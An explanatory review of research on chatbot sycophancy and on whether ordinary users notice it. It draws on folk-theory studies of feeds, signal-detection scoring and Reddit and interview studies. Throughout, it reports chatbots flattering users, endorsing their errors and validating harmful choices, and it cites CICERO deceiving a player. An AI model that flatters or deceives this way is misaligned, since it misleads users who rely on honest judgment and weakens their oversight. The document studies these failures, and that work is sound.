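# Folk theories of chatbot behavior and whether ordinary users can notice flattery

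## What chatbot flattery is and what noticing it would require

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a conversation by training on enormous amounts of text. These chatbots tend to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or merits warrant, which researchers call sycophancy.

Most conversations with chatbots involve only one person. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, contrast this with flattery between people, which often happens in meetings or classrooms where onlookers can ridicule it. When a chatbot calls someone's business plan brilliant, that user is often the only person who could catch the flattery, so it matters whether ordinary users notice it and whether noticing changes anything.

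### The forms it takes

Researchers first studied sycophantic agreement, in which a chatbot endorses a user's claim or belief that is wrong or unsupported. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot correctly answers no. The user replies, "I'm fairly sure it is," and the chatbot apologizes and says the wall is visible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) narrows the term to cases where the user's claim contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given. This excludes cases where the chatbot agrees with a wrong answer but would not have given the right one anyway.

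Flattery is open praise of the user or the user's work. For example, a job applicant asks a chatbot for comments on a cover letter that names the wrong company, and the chatbot calls the letter "compelling and beautifully structured" and suggests only a stronger last line. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most of the excessive praise from models was for something the user had made.

Some sycophantic answers contain neither a false claim nor a compliment. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains them through the sociological idea of face, the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. An answer can protect face by affirming what the user did. For example, a user writes, "I read my boyfriend's messages while he slept because he's been distant. Was that wrong?" and the chatbot replies that wanting reassurance is natural and that the user was looking after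 their own needs. An answer can also protect face by accepting the user's framing. A user asks how to make "a lazy colleague" answer email on Sundays, and the chatbot supplies five tactics without mentioning that the colleague may be off work. Both replies count as social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, self-image or framing, whether or not the answer also agrees with a stated claim. In the paper's tests, 76% of model answers to personal questions offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human answers.

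### Where the line falls

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test for sycophancy with three necessary conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a view of themselves; the answer shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny of the premise, or correction that the user needed. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, and neither is agreement with someone who happens to be right. For example, replying "That sounds exhausting" to someone who complains about a colleague is ordinary sympathy because it doesn't meet the third condition.

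The last condition is the hardest to judge. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's message may contain evidence, in which case moving toward the user's view can be rational. Automatic measures also have trouble with this condition. One scorer in ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, looks for validation of the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this scorer flags any acknowledgment of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply.

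Specialists also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Deferential language averaged close to zero, as did, on the whole, other behaviors that please the user as a person without open flattery. The group's average ratings were very stable, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that experts were interchangeable. Yet 94.3% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. They disagreed about which behaviors the label covers, which is different from failing to notice those behaviors, but some of them would agree with a lay user who calls an ingratiating answer "just polite".

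### Deception and manipulation

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as regularly producing false beliefs in people while pursuing some outcome other than truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, and the paper lists sycophancy as an instance. The reply about the Great Wall fits the definition well, but the five tactics for the colleague fit poorly because they leave an existing doubtful picture unchallenged. Du and colleagues make a similar point about flattery between people, which can exaggerate partial truths without including an outright falsehood. Plenty of deception also involves no flattery. For example, CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there.

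Manipulation is broader than deception, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat as a special case of it in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system acts on that incentive systematically (their working sense of "intent"), how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. On this account, whether flattery counts as manipulation depends partly on whether the user notices it. A user who sees the flattery, understands what it is doing and accepts it has been persuaded, while one who never sees it may have been manipulated. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) ties manipulation less closely to covertness, because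 a guilt trip can manipulate a person who sees what is going on. Praise could also manipulate someone who recognizes it as flattery.

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to calling language models sycophantic. They argue that a sycophant has always been someone who acts for a purpose, from the Athenian informer who denounced people over the export of figs to the modern courtier, and that language models have no purpose. They prefer "complacent", which describes a failure to challenge the user and places responsibility with developers. Most researchers still use "sycophantic" to describe a pattern in outputs, without any claim about motive. But the objection matters for what users believe, because a person can spot the behavior correctly and still be wrong about its cause.

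### How training on approval produces it

The usual explanation for chatbot flattery starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that share the asker's view, the scores will favor those answers too. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than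 about 6%, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

A small lean can nevertheless grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with an idealized form of the training in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's score and β the strength of the training. Take an invented case. Before training, 30% of a model's answers to some question endorse the user's mistake and 70% correct it. Every endorsing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e, about 2.7, and the share of endorsing answers rises from 30% to about 54%. A model that almost never endorsed the mistake would hardly change, because training of this kind reweights what is already there.

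When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers more strongly against a preference model, some forms of sycophancy rose while others fell. Still, 88.7% of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Germani and Spitale add that companies that track engagement and retention have little commercial reason to make pleasant conversations less agreeable.

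### Explaining and noticing

A folk theory is a user's informal explanation, built from experience and hearsay, of how a system works and why it behaves as it does, such as "it flatters me because the company wants me to keep paying." A mental model is the working picture a person uses to predict what the system will do next, such as "if I say I wrote this, it will go easy on me, so I'll say a friend did." The second user has no account of training, but the prediction is sound, since Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more favorable feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. The first user's theory has some truth to it, but that user may still take no precautions against flattery.

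"Noticing" can refer to at least three states of mind. General awareness is knowing that chatbots tend to flatter. Recognition is seeing that a particular answer is sycophantic. Awareness of influence is knowing that a sycophantic answer has changed one's own belief, confidence or plan. Suppose a woman knows that chatbots tend to flatter, but when one calls her plan to quit her job "courageous and well thought through", she takes this as a fair assessment. She has general awareness but not recognition. Her brother gets the same answer about his own plan and sees that it is flattery, but doesn't realize that it led him to resign a week earlier than he otherwise would have. He lacks awareness of influence.

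Studies capture different parts of noticing flattery, depending on their method. Some collect unprompted remarks from interviews, online discussions or open comment boxes. A remark about flattery is good evidence that the person had it in mind, but silence is weak evidence that they did not, since people leave much unsaid.

Other studies compare ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, people trusted a sycophantic model more. This shows that the difference between the models affected people's ratings, but not that anyone recognized it as flattery. If anything, the higher trust suggests that many did not.

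Researchers can also ask people directly whether an answer seems sycophantic. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote a six-item questionnaire on perceived sycophancy and tested it on answers at five levels of validation. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, as intended, but trust and perceived competence rose and then fell, so people seem to like some validation but discount it when there is a lot. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a similar instrument. Both are recent. None of the common measures reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) covered how people perceive sycophancy. Asking can also bias the answers, because, as Carroll and colleagues note about manipulation in general, the question itself can predispose people to say yes.

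Awareness of influence is the hardest to establish, because people's own reports alone cannot show whether an answer swayed them. A researcher has to measure the effect by comparing people who received the sycophantic answer with people who did not, and then ask the first group whether the answer swayed them.

### From noticing to a check

User oversight means that users notice bad behavior by an AI system and act so that someone corrects it or its effect stays limited. The European Union's data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), considers human oversight of automated decisions effective only if the human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is meant for professional operators. Chatbot users haven't been appointed to oversee the system and probably opened the conversation for some other reason, but the standard fits them well enough, and it implies a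 chain of conditions.

To notice flattery, a user must first be able to see evidence of it in their own conversations, and some sycophancy leaves none. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a form called moral sycophancy, in which a model takes the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is. If a husband and wife separately describe the same quarrel, the model may tell each of them that they were right. Either answer could be defensible, so the fault appears only when someone compares the two, which the couple may well not do.

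When flattery leaves a trace, the user has to notice it and recognize flattery as the cause. A wrong answer that repeats the user's own mistake looks much like an ordinary error, and a user who takes it for one may just ask the chatbot to double-check, with their own opinion still in the conversation. Users may also misread praise as a sign that their work is good.

The user must also mind being flattered, which is far from certain, since 74.5% of the experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. A user who does mind then has to act. They can discount the answer, ask again without revealing their own view, consult a person, or complain to the company, as many did before OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The first three protect one user in one conversation, and only a complaint or the visible departure of many customers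 reaches the people who train the model.

Many cases of sycophancy will fail at least one of the five conditions (trace, notice, attribution, minding, action). If a case had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, about a third of cases would meet all five. The 80% figure is an invented example, and it errs on the high side.

### Scoring a user as a detector

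How good a user is at recognition in the case is something researchers can put a number on. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, look at human oversight through signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is sycophancy. The hit rate is the share of sycophantic answers that a person flags as sycophantic. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-sycophantic answers that the same person flags. Neither means much alone, since someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

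d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart.

A hypothetical user who flags 60% of sycophantic answers and 40% of the others has a d′ of about 0.5, since z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(40%) is about −0.25. If one answer in ten is sycophantic, then out of 1,000 answers the user flags 60 of the 100 sycophantic ones and 360 of the other 900. Of those 420 flags, 60 are correct, or about 14%, compared with 10% for flagging at random. If half of all answers were sycophantic, 60% of the same user's flags would be correct, so how much to trust a user's complaint depends heavily on how common sycophancy is.

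The table adds three more invented users, again with one sycophantic answer in ten.

| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 14% |
| More suspicious | 80% | 63% | 0.5 | 12% |
| More trusting | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Sharper | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 50% |

The first three users have the same ability and differ only in their threshold, the amount of evidence they want before they flag an answer. Thresholds can change without any change in skill. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard theory, in which the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Someone about to sign a contract therefore has reason to flag answers on less evidence than someone asking about a poem. A warning that chatbots flatter could turn the first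 user into the suspicious one. The hit rate would rise from 60% to 80%, but so would the rate of false alarms.

All of this requires knowing which answers are flattering, and the experts' disagreement shows how unreliable labels for the subtler forms would be. Many experimenters avoid the problem by giving chatbots different instructions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, compares a chatbot instructed to support the user's views with one instructed to stay impartial. But the label then describes the instruction rather than each answer, and a chatbot told to agree will sometimes agree with a person who is right.

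## Interviews and field studies of how people explain algorithms

Whether a user flags an answer depends partly on what they already believe about the system. Researchers began studying such beliefs long before chatbots. In 1986 Willett Kempton of Michigan State University described two folk theories of the home thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep a set temperature, while in the valve theory it works like a tap, so a higher setting lets more heat through. The feedback theory is closer to how thermostats work, but according to the Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, people with the valve theory sometimes got more out of their thermostats, including lower energy use.

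The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that people form mental models of a system by using it, as Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) summarize in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*. These models are incomplete and technically inaccurate, but people keep adjusting them until they work well enough.

Social media feeds made such beliefs harder to study, because companies don't publish the rules that select and order posts. Interviewers could record what users believed but could seldom tell whether it was correct.

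### Users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, first asked whether people knew that Facebook filtered their News Feed at all. They recruited 40 users around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and income. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Facebook's algorithm left many such stories out, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) expected to see everything and thought they missed posts only because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

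The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, a tool they had built that put two columns side by side. One held every story the person's friends had posted that week, or over a shorter period for people with many friends, and the other held only the stories Facebook had shown. Some participants found friends in the first column whom they never saw in their feed. Some had already noticed the absence but had attributed it to the friends rather than to the algorithm. Seven had assumed that those friends didn't post. One had thought that a friend had deactivated her account because of family trouble, and another had taken a friend's silence to mean that they weren't close.

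Rader and Gray (2015) found similar explanations in *Understanding User Beliefs About Algorithmic Curation in the Facebook News Feed*. In Alvarado and colleagues' summary of the study's six categories of belief, some users thought posts were missing because friends had chosen to exclude certain people from the audience. Others blamed the News Feed itself, and some saw no selection.

The other 15 people in the FeedVis study had found out about the filter in several ways, and some gave more than one. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared. One of them, with more than 900 friends, felt that only about 30 ever showed up. Seven had reasoned that so many friends must produce too much material for one page, and three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. The aware group visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the unaware group,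 and all 15 had tried to adjust their feed. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned that Facebook shows page managers how many people each story reaches. Awareness had no noticeable relationship to years of membership or to the share of friends' stories that Facebook hid.

Eslami and colleagues conclude that, without outside information, people need to engage actively with an algorithm to learn about it, and that mere exposure isn't enough. The data fit this conclusion, but they come from a small group at one point in time. Causation could also run the other way, since people who know about a filter have more reason to open its settings.

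Learning about the filter angered many participants at first. But when they could rearrange the results, they moved only 17% of the stories between "shown" and "hidden", though they moved 43% of their friends between categories. More than half came to appreciate the filtering during the session. Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 83% said they had changed how they used Facebook, and 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One had stopped using Facebook because not being told about the filtering felt like being lied to.

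### How a folk theory forms and changes

People often start to theorize when something breaks an expectation, such as when a close friend's news never appears in their feed, and they then look for information. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) studied this search in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around a US university about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. Interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for their posts. They then asked where the belief behind each card came from. Finally, they offered cards with factors from earlier research and asked for a revised arrangement.

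Participants based their theories on what they saw on the platform and what they picked up elsewhere, and most theories combined several pieces of information. Some people revised their theories far more readily than others. DeVito and colleagues stress that users judge a folk theory by whether it helps them reach their goals, so they can keep a "good enough" theory even if it is incorrect. The researchers also cite findings from cognitive science that people care little whether their theories are consistent and can hold several at once.

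People can also form a theory with little direct experience of the system. In 2017 DeVito and colleagues published an analysis of public tweets about Twitter's introduction of an algorithmic feed, which many users resisted because they feared what it would do. One folk theory from that period was that the algorithm shows people whatever the platform wants them to see. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that this theory helps people make sense of a feed afterward but does little to help them predict it.

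People also mention the company when they explain YouTube's recommendations. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, none of whom had formal training in computing. The viewers generally knew that an algorithm recommended videos but had a limited understanding of how. They attributed the recommendations to themselves, other users, the algorithm and the organization behind it. Someone who says a chatbot flatters people so that the company can keep customers also attributes its behavior to the organization.

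People's theories of an algorithm affect what they do. The FeedVis interviews also produced *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), which describes ten folk theories of the News Feed. Under the "personal engagement" theory, the more a person interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts appear. Under the "global popularity" theory, widely liked stories spread further, and under the "Eye of Providence" theory, Facebook is all-seeing and ultimately unknowable. This last theory may well explain a strange feed, but it doesn't suggest a way to change it. Quartz reports that when the researchers asked participants how they would change their feed, the participants used only two of the ten theories: personal engagement and the "control panel" theory, in which Facebook follows the user's settings and choices to hide things. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change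 their feed.

Theories also affect what people look at. Popowski and colleagues showed participants feeds ranked by various rules and asked how they thought each feed worked. When the ranking did not use likes, views or other engagement counts, 44% of participants still thought it did. These counts appear beside every post, and people expect them to matter.

People may add to a theory that fails rather than drop it. More than 50 of Popowski and colleagues' participants described adding factors after they got practice questions wrong. One started with the time of posting, then added engagement, and then wondered about political content. Few people who named several factors explained how the factors combined. A theory without that explanation is hard to refute, because some mixture of time, likes and politics will fit almost any feed. A chatbot user could protect a theory in the same way, for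 example by deciding that the chatbot flatters people when they are upset, or in long conversations, or after an update.

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of people who explained their thinking at length. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, instead collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. With a second sample of 1,547, they grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together. They repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people. Surveys like these can show which theories are common, but interviews are better at showing how a person came to hold one.

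### What happens when people see more of the workings

Designers use the word "seam" for a visible hint about how an automated process works. FeedVis added seams to Facebook by revealing which posts were missing. According to *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), this let users form several theories and compare them more easily. *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), a dissertation by FeedVis's lead researcher, reports that more transparency about a filter for online reviews improved people's understanding of its decisions but didn't change whether they agreed with them.

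Springer and Whittaker found that transparency can also unsettle people who already understood an algorithm correctly. They built the E-meter, a program that scored how positive or negative a piece of writing was by combining the positive and negative weights of the words it knew. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also colored individual words to show their weights.

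In the first study, 12 students wrote about an emotional experience. The colored words helped some students who had been confused by the gauge alone. One student worked out that the program had probably scored "my best friend getting arrested" too positively because of the words "best friend". Another had assumed, roughly correctly, that the program compared the number of positive and negative words, but began to doubt this after seeing the colors ("I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart").

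In the second study, each of 41 participants used one version. Springer and Whittaker measured the gap between how positive people thought their writing was and how positive they thought the E-meter had rated it. Among people who saw only the gauge, those with a larger gap rated the E-meter as much less accurate (a correlation of −0.90), but there was no reliable correlation among people who saw the colored words. In the fitted model, the colors lowered perceived accuracy by about 1.4 points when there was no gap and raised it once the gap exceeded about 1.3 points. People whose expectations were not met found the detail reassuring, while people satisfied with the result started to notice mistakes, such as the program scoring "not thrilled" as positive.

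The users of the gauge judged its accuracy largely by whether the program agreed with them, which was reasonable because they knew their own feelings. Agreement would be a bad test of a chatbot's opinion of their business plan, because a sycophantic answer would easily pass.

People may not foresee how detail will affect them. For a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker had 100 people use both versions. Participants expected the more detailed one to perform better but changed their minds after trying it. The paper suggests that designers start with simple feedback, which may help people form a working theory of the system but can also hide its errors.

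Controls can also reassure people without doing anything. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which placebo controls made users more satisfied with their news feed, so satisfaction with a control is weak evidence that it works. They also cite evidence that people may rate even random output as moderately accurate. A chatbot setting labeled "more honest" might likewise satisfy users even if the flattery continued, though neither finding came from a chatbot.

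### When people predict an algorithm correctly

Popowski and colleagues built the algorithms themselves, so they could check whether people's theories were correct. They argue that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if its rule is available, compact and aligned. An available rule uses something that comes to mind easily, such as likes. A compact rule forms a single idea rather than a collection of unrelated ones. A rule is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way, which differs from the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI safety.

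One study tested three conditions, that a rule be available, compact and aligned, with 1,250 people in the United States. About 50 people saw each of 25 rules for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Ranking by likes met all three conditions. Ranking by the share of commas in the punctuation was not available, because few people would think of it. One rule put well-written posts first if they had many likes and badly written posts first otherwise, so it was not compact. Another ranked posts by how factual they seemed but added random errors, so it was not aligned. The number of calculations didn't matter in itself, and some rules that met all three conditions used a large language model to score the posts.

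Participants saw posts that their assigned rule had ranked very high or very low, but nobody told them the rule. They practiced predicting which of two new posts would rank higher and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did the same without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People averaged 85% when the rule met all three conditions and 54% when it didn't. Average accuracy was at most 61.6% for any rule that failed a condition and at least 79.6% for every rule that met all three. Meeting one or two conditions brought no statistically significant gain.

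Part of this result follows from the definitions, since anyone who knows the rule and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The more informative finding is that a consistent rule is still hard to discover when it is unfamiliar or combines unrelated ideas. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described a rule that closely matched the real one, and 125 of those 133 had a rule that met all three conditions.

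Some people also predicted well with the wrong theory. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, because length in this set of posts happened to correlate with the likes, retweets and views that the actual rule used. As with Kempton's thermostats, success doesn't show that a person understands the system, and a theory like this could fail on different posts.

### Fans who work out algorithms together

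Fan communities suggest that ordinary users can influence an opaque system. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years observing 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs and interviewed 15 ordinary members. The clubs try to make pop stars more visible online because the fans believe that brands look at measures of this visibility when choosing whom to hire.

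The organizers speak of "decoding" an algorithm. They collect instructions that other clubs have published, adapt them to their own members, try them out and revise them. One organizer heard from a fan who worked at the company behind Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, that interacting with the top post on a topic would help the topic trend. Her club tried it, and the topic trended for about two hours. She took this as verification and announced that the new instructions worked.

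This was not a controlled test, and the topic might have trended anyway. Xiao and colleagues report that improvements are often visible only to the organizers and don't show up in objective metrics. Fans have also been unable to work out some of the rules. On the video site BiliBili, they had heard that a video needed 100,000 plays in 24 hours, along with enough likes and comments, to reach the trending list. But some videos reached the list with fewer plays, and others with more plays did not. One organizer said fans could only keep experimenting.

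Still, fans can have a large effect on platforms without fully understanding their algorithms. In December 2020 Weibo created a separate trending section for entertainment after fan communities repeatedly manipulated the main list. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push songs up its rankings.

The fans' success depends on organization and on results that everyone can see. Organizers estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join in daily actions and 3% to 5% in more complicated ones. In a club with a million followers, even 3% is 30,000 people. They can all watch the same public ranking, and another club may already have tried the same tactic. They also have a clear goal of raising their star's position. Chatbot users who want less flattery have no such ranking, and many other users may not want less. Users who influence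 a system can also make its results worse for everyone else, as fans did when they crowded public news out of Weibo's trending list.

### What a private chat lacks

A Facebook user who suspects that a friend's post is missing can check the friend's page. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel sees only one answer. To compare it with the answer the other person's account would get, they have to ask again from that side. They can do this in a new conversation, but if the chatbot remembers earlier ones, the second answer may also favor them. They also need a reason to make the comparison. Users can be surprised when a friend's posts are missing, but praise for a plan they already like probably won't surprise them.

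A chat also offers fewer clues about what shaped the result. Posts carry dates and like counts, and managers of Facebook pages could see how many people each story reached. A chatbot's answer doesn't show how far it moved toward the user's opinion. Users also rarely learn whether they judged an answer correctly. Popowski and colleagues told participants after each practice question whether they were right, but someone whose chatbot praised their decision to leave a job may not find out for months, if ever, whether the praise was deserved.

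Users can make up for some of this by talking to each other. Someone may learn from a friend's story that chatbots flatter, but that won't necessarily help them recognize flattery in their own conversation, where the question, the wording and the answer are all different. To check a suspicion together, users would have to ask the chatbot the same question from opposite sides and share the results, as fan clubs do with their experiments.

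The rule "it takes my side" meets two of Popowski and colleagues' three conditions, since it is available and compact. But chatbots also contradict people, so the rule will often be wrong about a particular answer. The experiment didn't include personalized algorithms, but the researchers suspect that a rule such as "it picks what I like" could be both available and aligned. They also warn that detecting an error may require more than predicting what a system will do. A student may correctly predict that a chatbot will praise their essay and still not know whether the essay is good.

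## What chatbot users say about flattery and its causes

Some chatbot users share their experiences online. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members and no affiliation with OpenAI. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments that 54,014 users wrote between July and December 2025.

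### How Reddit users catch it

Many people describe flattery without using the word "sycophancy", so the researchers needed other search terms. They ran a topic-finding program over 21 research papers and kept 73 keywords that a second program rated as close enough in meaning to "sycophancy". Some, such as "flattery" and "praise", fit well, but others, such as "letter", "press" and "political", could match many unrelated posts. The researchers then read the posts and comments, removed irrelevant ones by hand, and labeled what the rest described, grouping 138 initial labels into broader themes. They paraphrased every quotation to protect users' identities.

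The easiest sign of flattery to spot is stock praise. ChatGPT often opened its answers with words like "perfect" or "beautiful", whatever the user had asked. It told one user, who just wanted an answer, that their question separated people who merely know React, a tool for building websites, from people who truly understand it. Some users also counted closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as a sign of flattery, because they thought the offers were meant to keep people engaged.

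Other users tested the chatbot on something they already knew. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported them anyway. Others compared its praise with what they knew about the quality of their own writing, or pretended to be someone else.

Users also compare sources by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, checking a book or a search engine, or looking at different versions of ChatGPT. But comparisons from memory can be wrong. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April and became overly agreeable after May. If the user meant 2025, this memory is hard to reconcile with the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew that April.

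Finally, users notice contradictions. One described ChatGPT giving an answer and later reversing it, on subjects including dental care, cars and current events. Others saw its position change with the wording of the question.

These methods give users different kinds of evidence. Stock praise is visible in the answer itself, so users can recognize flattery in a particular case, but only when it is open. Planting a bad business idea shows that the chatbot will support bad ideas, which makes users more aware of flattery in general but doesn't tell them whether the real idea they shared last week was any good. If Claude criticizes a plan that ChatGPT praised, the user still has to work out which is right. And chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a reversed answer isn't always caused by sycophancy.

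### What they do next

Many users who notice flattery try to prevent it, and about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions for doing so. Some users ask ChatGPT to list their blind spots or tell it to challenge faulty reasoning. Others hide their own opinion. One user asked whether bananas were causing an allergic reaction and got an answer that leaned heavily toward allergy, so they now ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general. Another compared ChatGPT to a toddler and advised telling it what to do instead of what not to do. Someone else replaced "You are" with "Be" in the settings and reported a much more robotic tone. These users judged the results themselves, so their reports can't establish whether the instructions work.

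Other users skip the compliments, switch to a rival such as Grok, or stop discussing personal matters with chatbots. One user who switched to Grok was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude.

ChatGPT's praise convinced one user that a project would succeed. When the user later came to believe that OpenAI had designed the flattery on purpose, they lost all motivation and quit. This account is rare because the user recognized the influence and could say how the praise had affected their confidence. They may also have overcorrected, because undeserved praise doesn't show that a project is bad.

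### Why the counts are not a detection rate

Noshin and colleagues estimated how common each theme was by counting posts and comments that contained words from a list. By this measure, 9.46% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive ones. At least four-fifths of the discussion fell into neither group, and a word count can easily classify a sarcastic "I just love being called a genius" as approval, so these figures don't establish that users are evenly divided.

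The other counts have similar problems. Only 0.05% of the discussion attributed sycophancy to RLHF, but a search for technical terms could miss a comment like "the testers kept picking the nice answers".

To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to know how many sycophantic answers users received, including those nobody noticed. More accurate counting still wouldn't provide that number, because people who mistake flattery for a fair assessment don't complain about it on Reddit.

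Two groups of 1,000 users who all receive flattering answers could write the same number of posts about the flattery, even if people in one group were five times as likely to notice it. If 500 people in the first group notice and a tenth of them write a post, that group produces 50 posts. If 100 people in the second group notice and half of them write a post, that group also produces 50.

Readers can't estimate a false-alarm rate from the posts either, because they seldom see the whole conversation and can't tell whether the praise was deserved. The choice of board also biases the sample. Noshin and colleagues picked r/ChatGPT partly because it had more posts about sycophancy than other AI boards, and they note that Reddit's users tend to be younger, Western and comfortable with technology. Their study is good evidence that some people notice flattery and of how they do it, but it can't show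 how many people miss it.

### Flattery next to a plainer answer

*The Siren Song of LLMs*, an interview study by Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), recorded who failed to notice "dark patterns" in chatbot answers. The term comes from web design, where it means features that mislead or pressure people, such as a hidden button for canceling a subscription. The study applied it to answers that steer users through language, whether or not anyone designed them to.

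The 34 participants were 18 to 29 years old and had all used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Each read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with two answers to the same request, one with a manipulative pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive. Participants counted as recognizing the pattern if they found the answer containing it manipulative and could explain how.

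Participants recognized some chatbot behaviors much more often than others. In one scenario, a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about bedroom lighting, and 31 of the 34 participants objected. In another, the chatbot gave the user an inflated estimate of their IQ, and only 17 recognized the excessive flattery. One participant said she would have assumed that the chatbot was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. Another said the flattery would have subtly influenced her without the interviewer's explanation.

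The totals in Shi and colleagues' study are inconsistent. They report recognition in 310 of 374 comparisons (82.9%), but also an average of about 7.5 of 11 patterns recognized per person (68%). For flattery, they count 17 people who recognized it in one analysis and 25 in another. The higher figures may include people who agreed only after the interviewer described the pattern, so 17 of 34 is probably the better estimate of how many participants noticed flattery themselves.

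Even that figure may be too high for everyday use, because the interviewer asked about manipulation and participants had a plainer answer for comparison. In another scenario, a user had stopped taking medication and felt they were on a spiritual path. One answer praised their courage, and the other acknowledged their feelings and recommended talking to a healthcare provider. One participant found the praise heartwarming until she read the other answer, and then felt deceived. In an ordinary chat, she would have seen only one answer. The published recognition rates also cover only the manipulative answers, so readers can't tell how often the same people would flag a harmless one.

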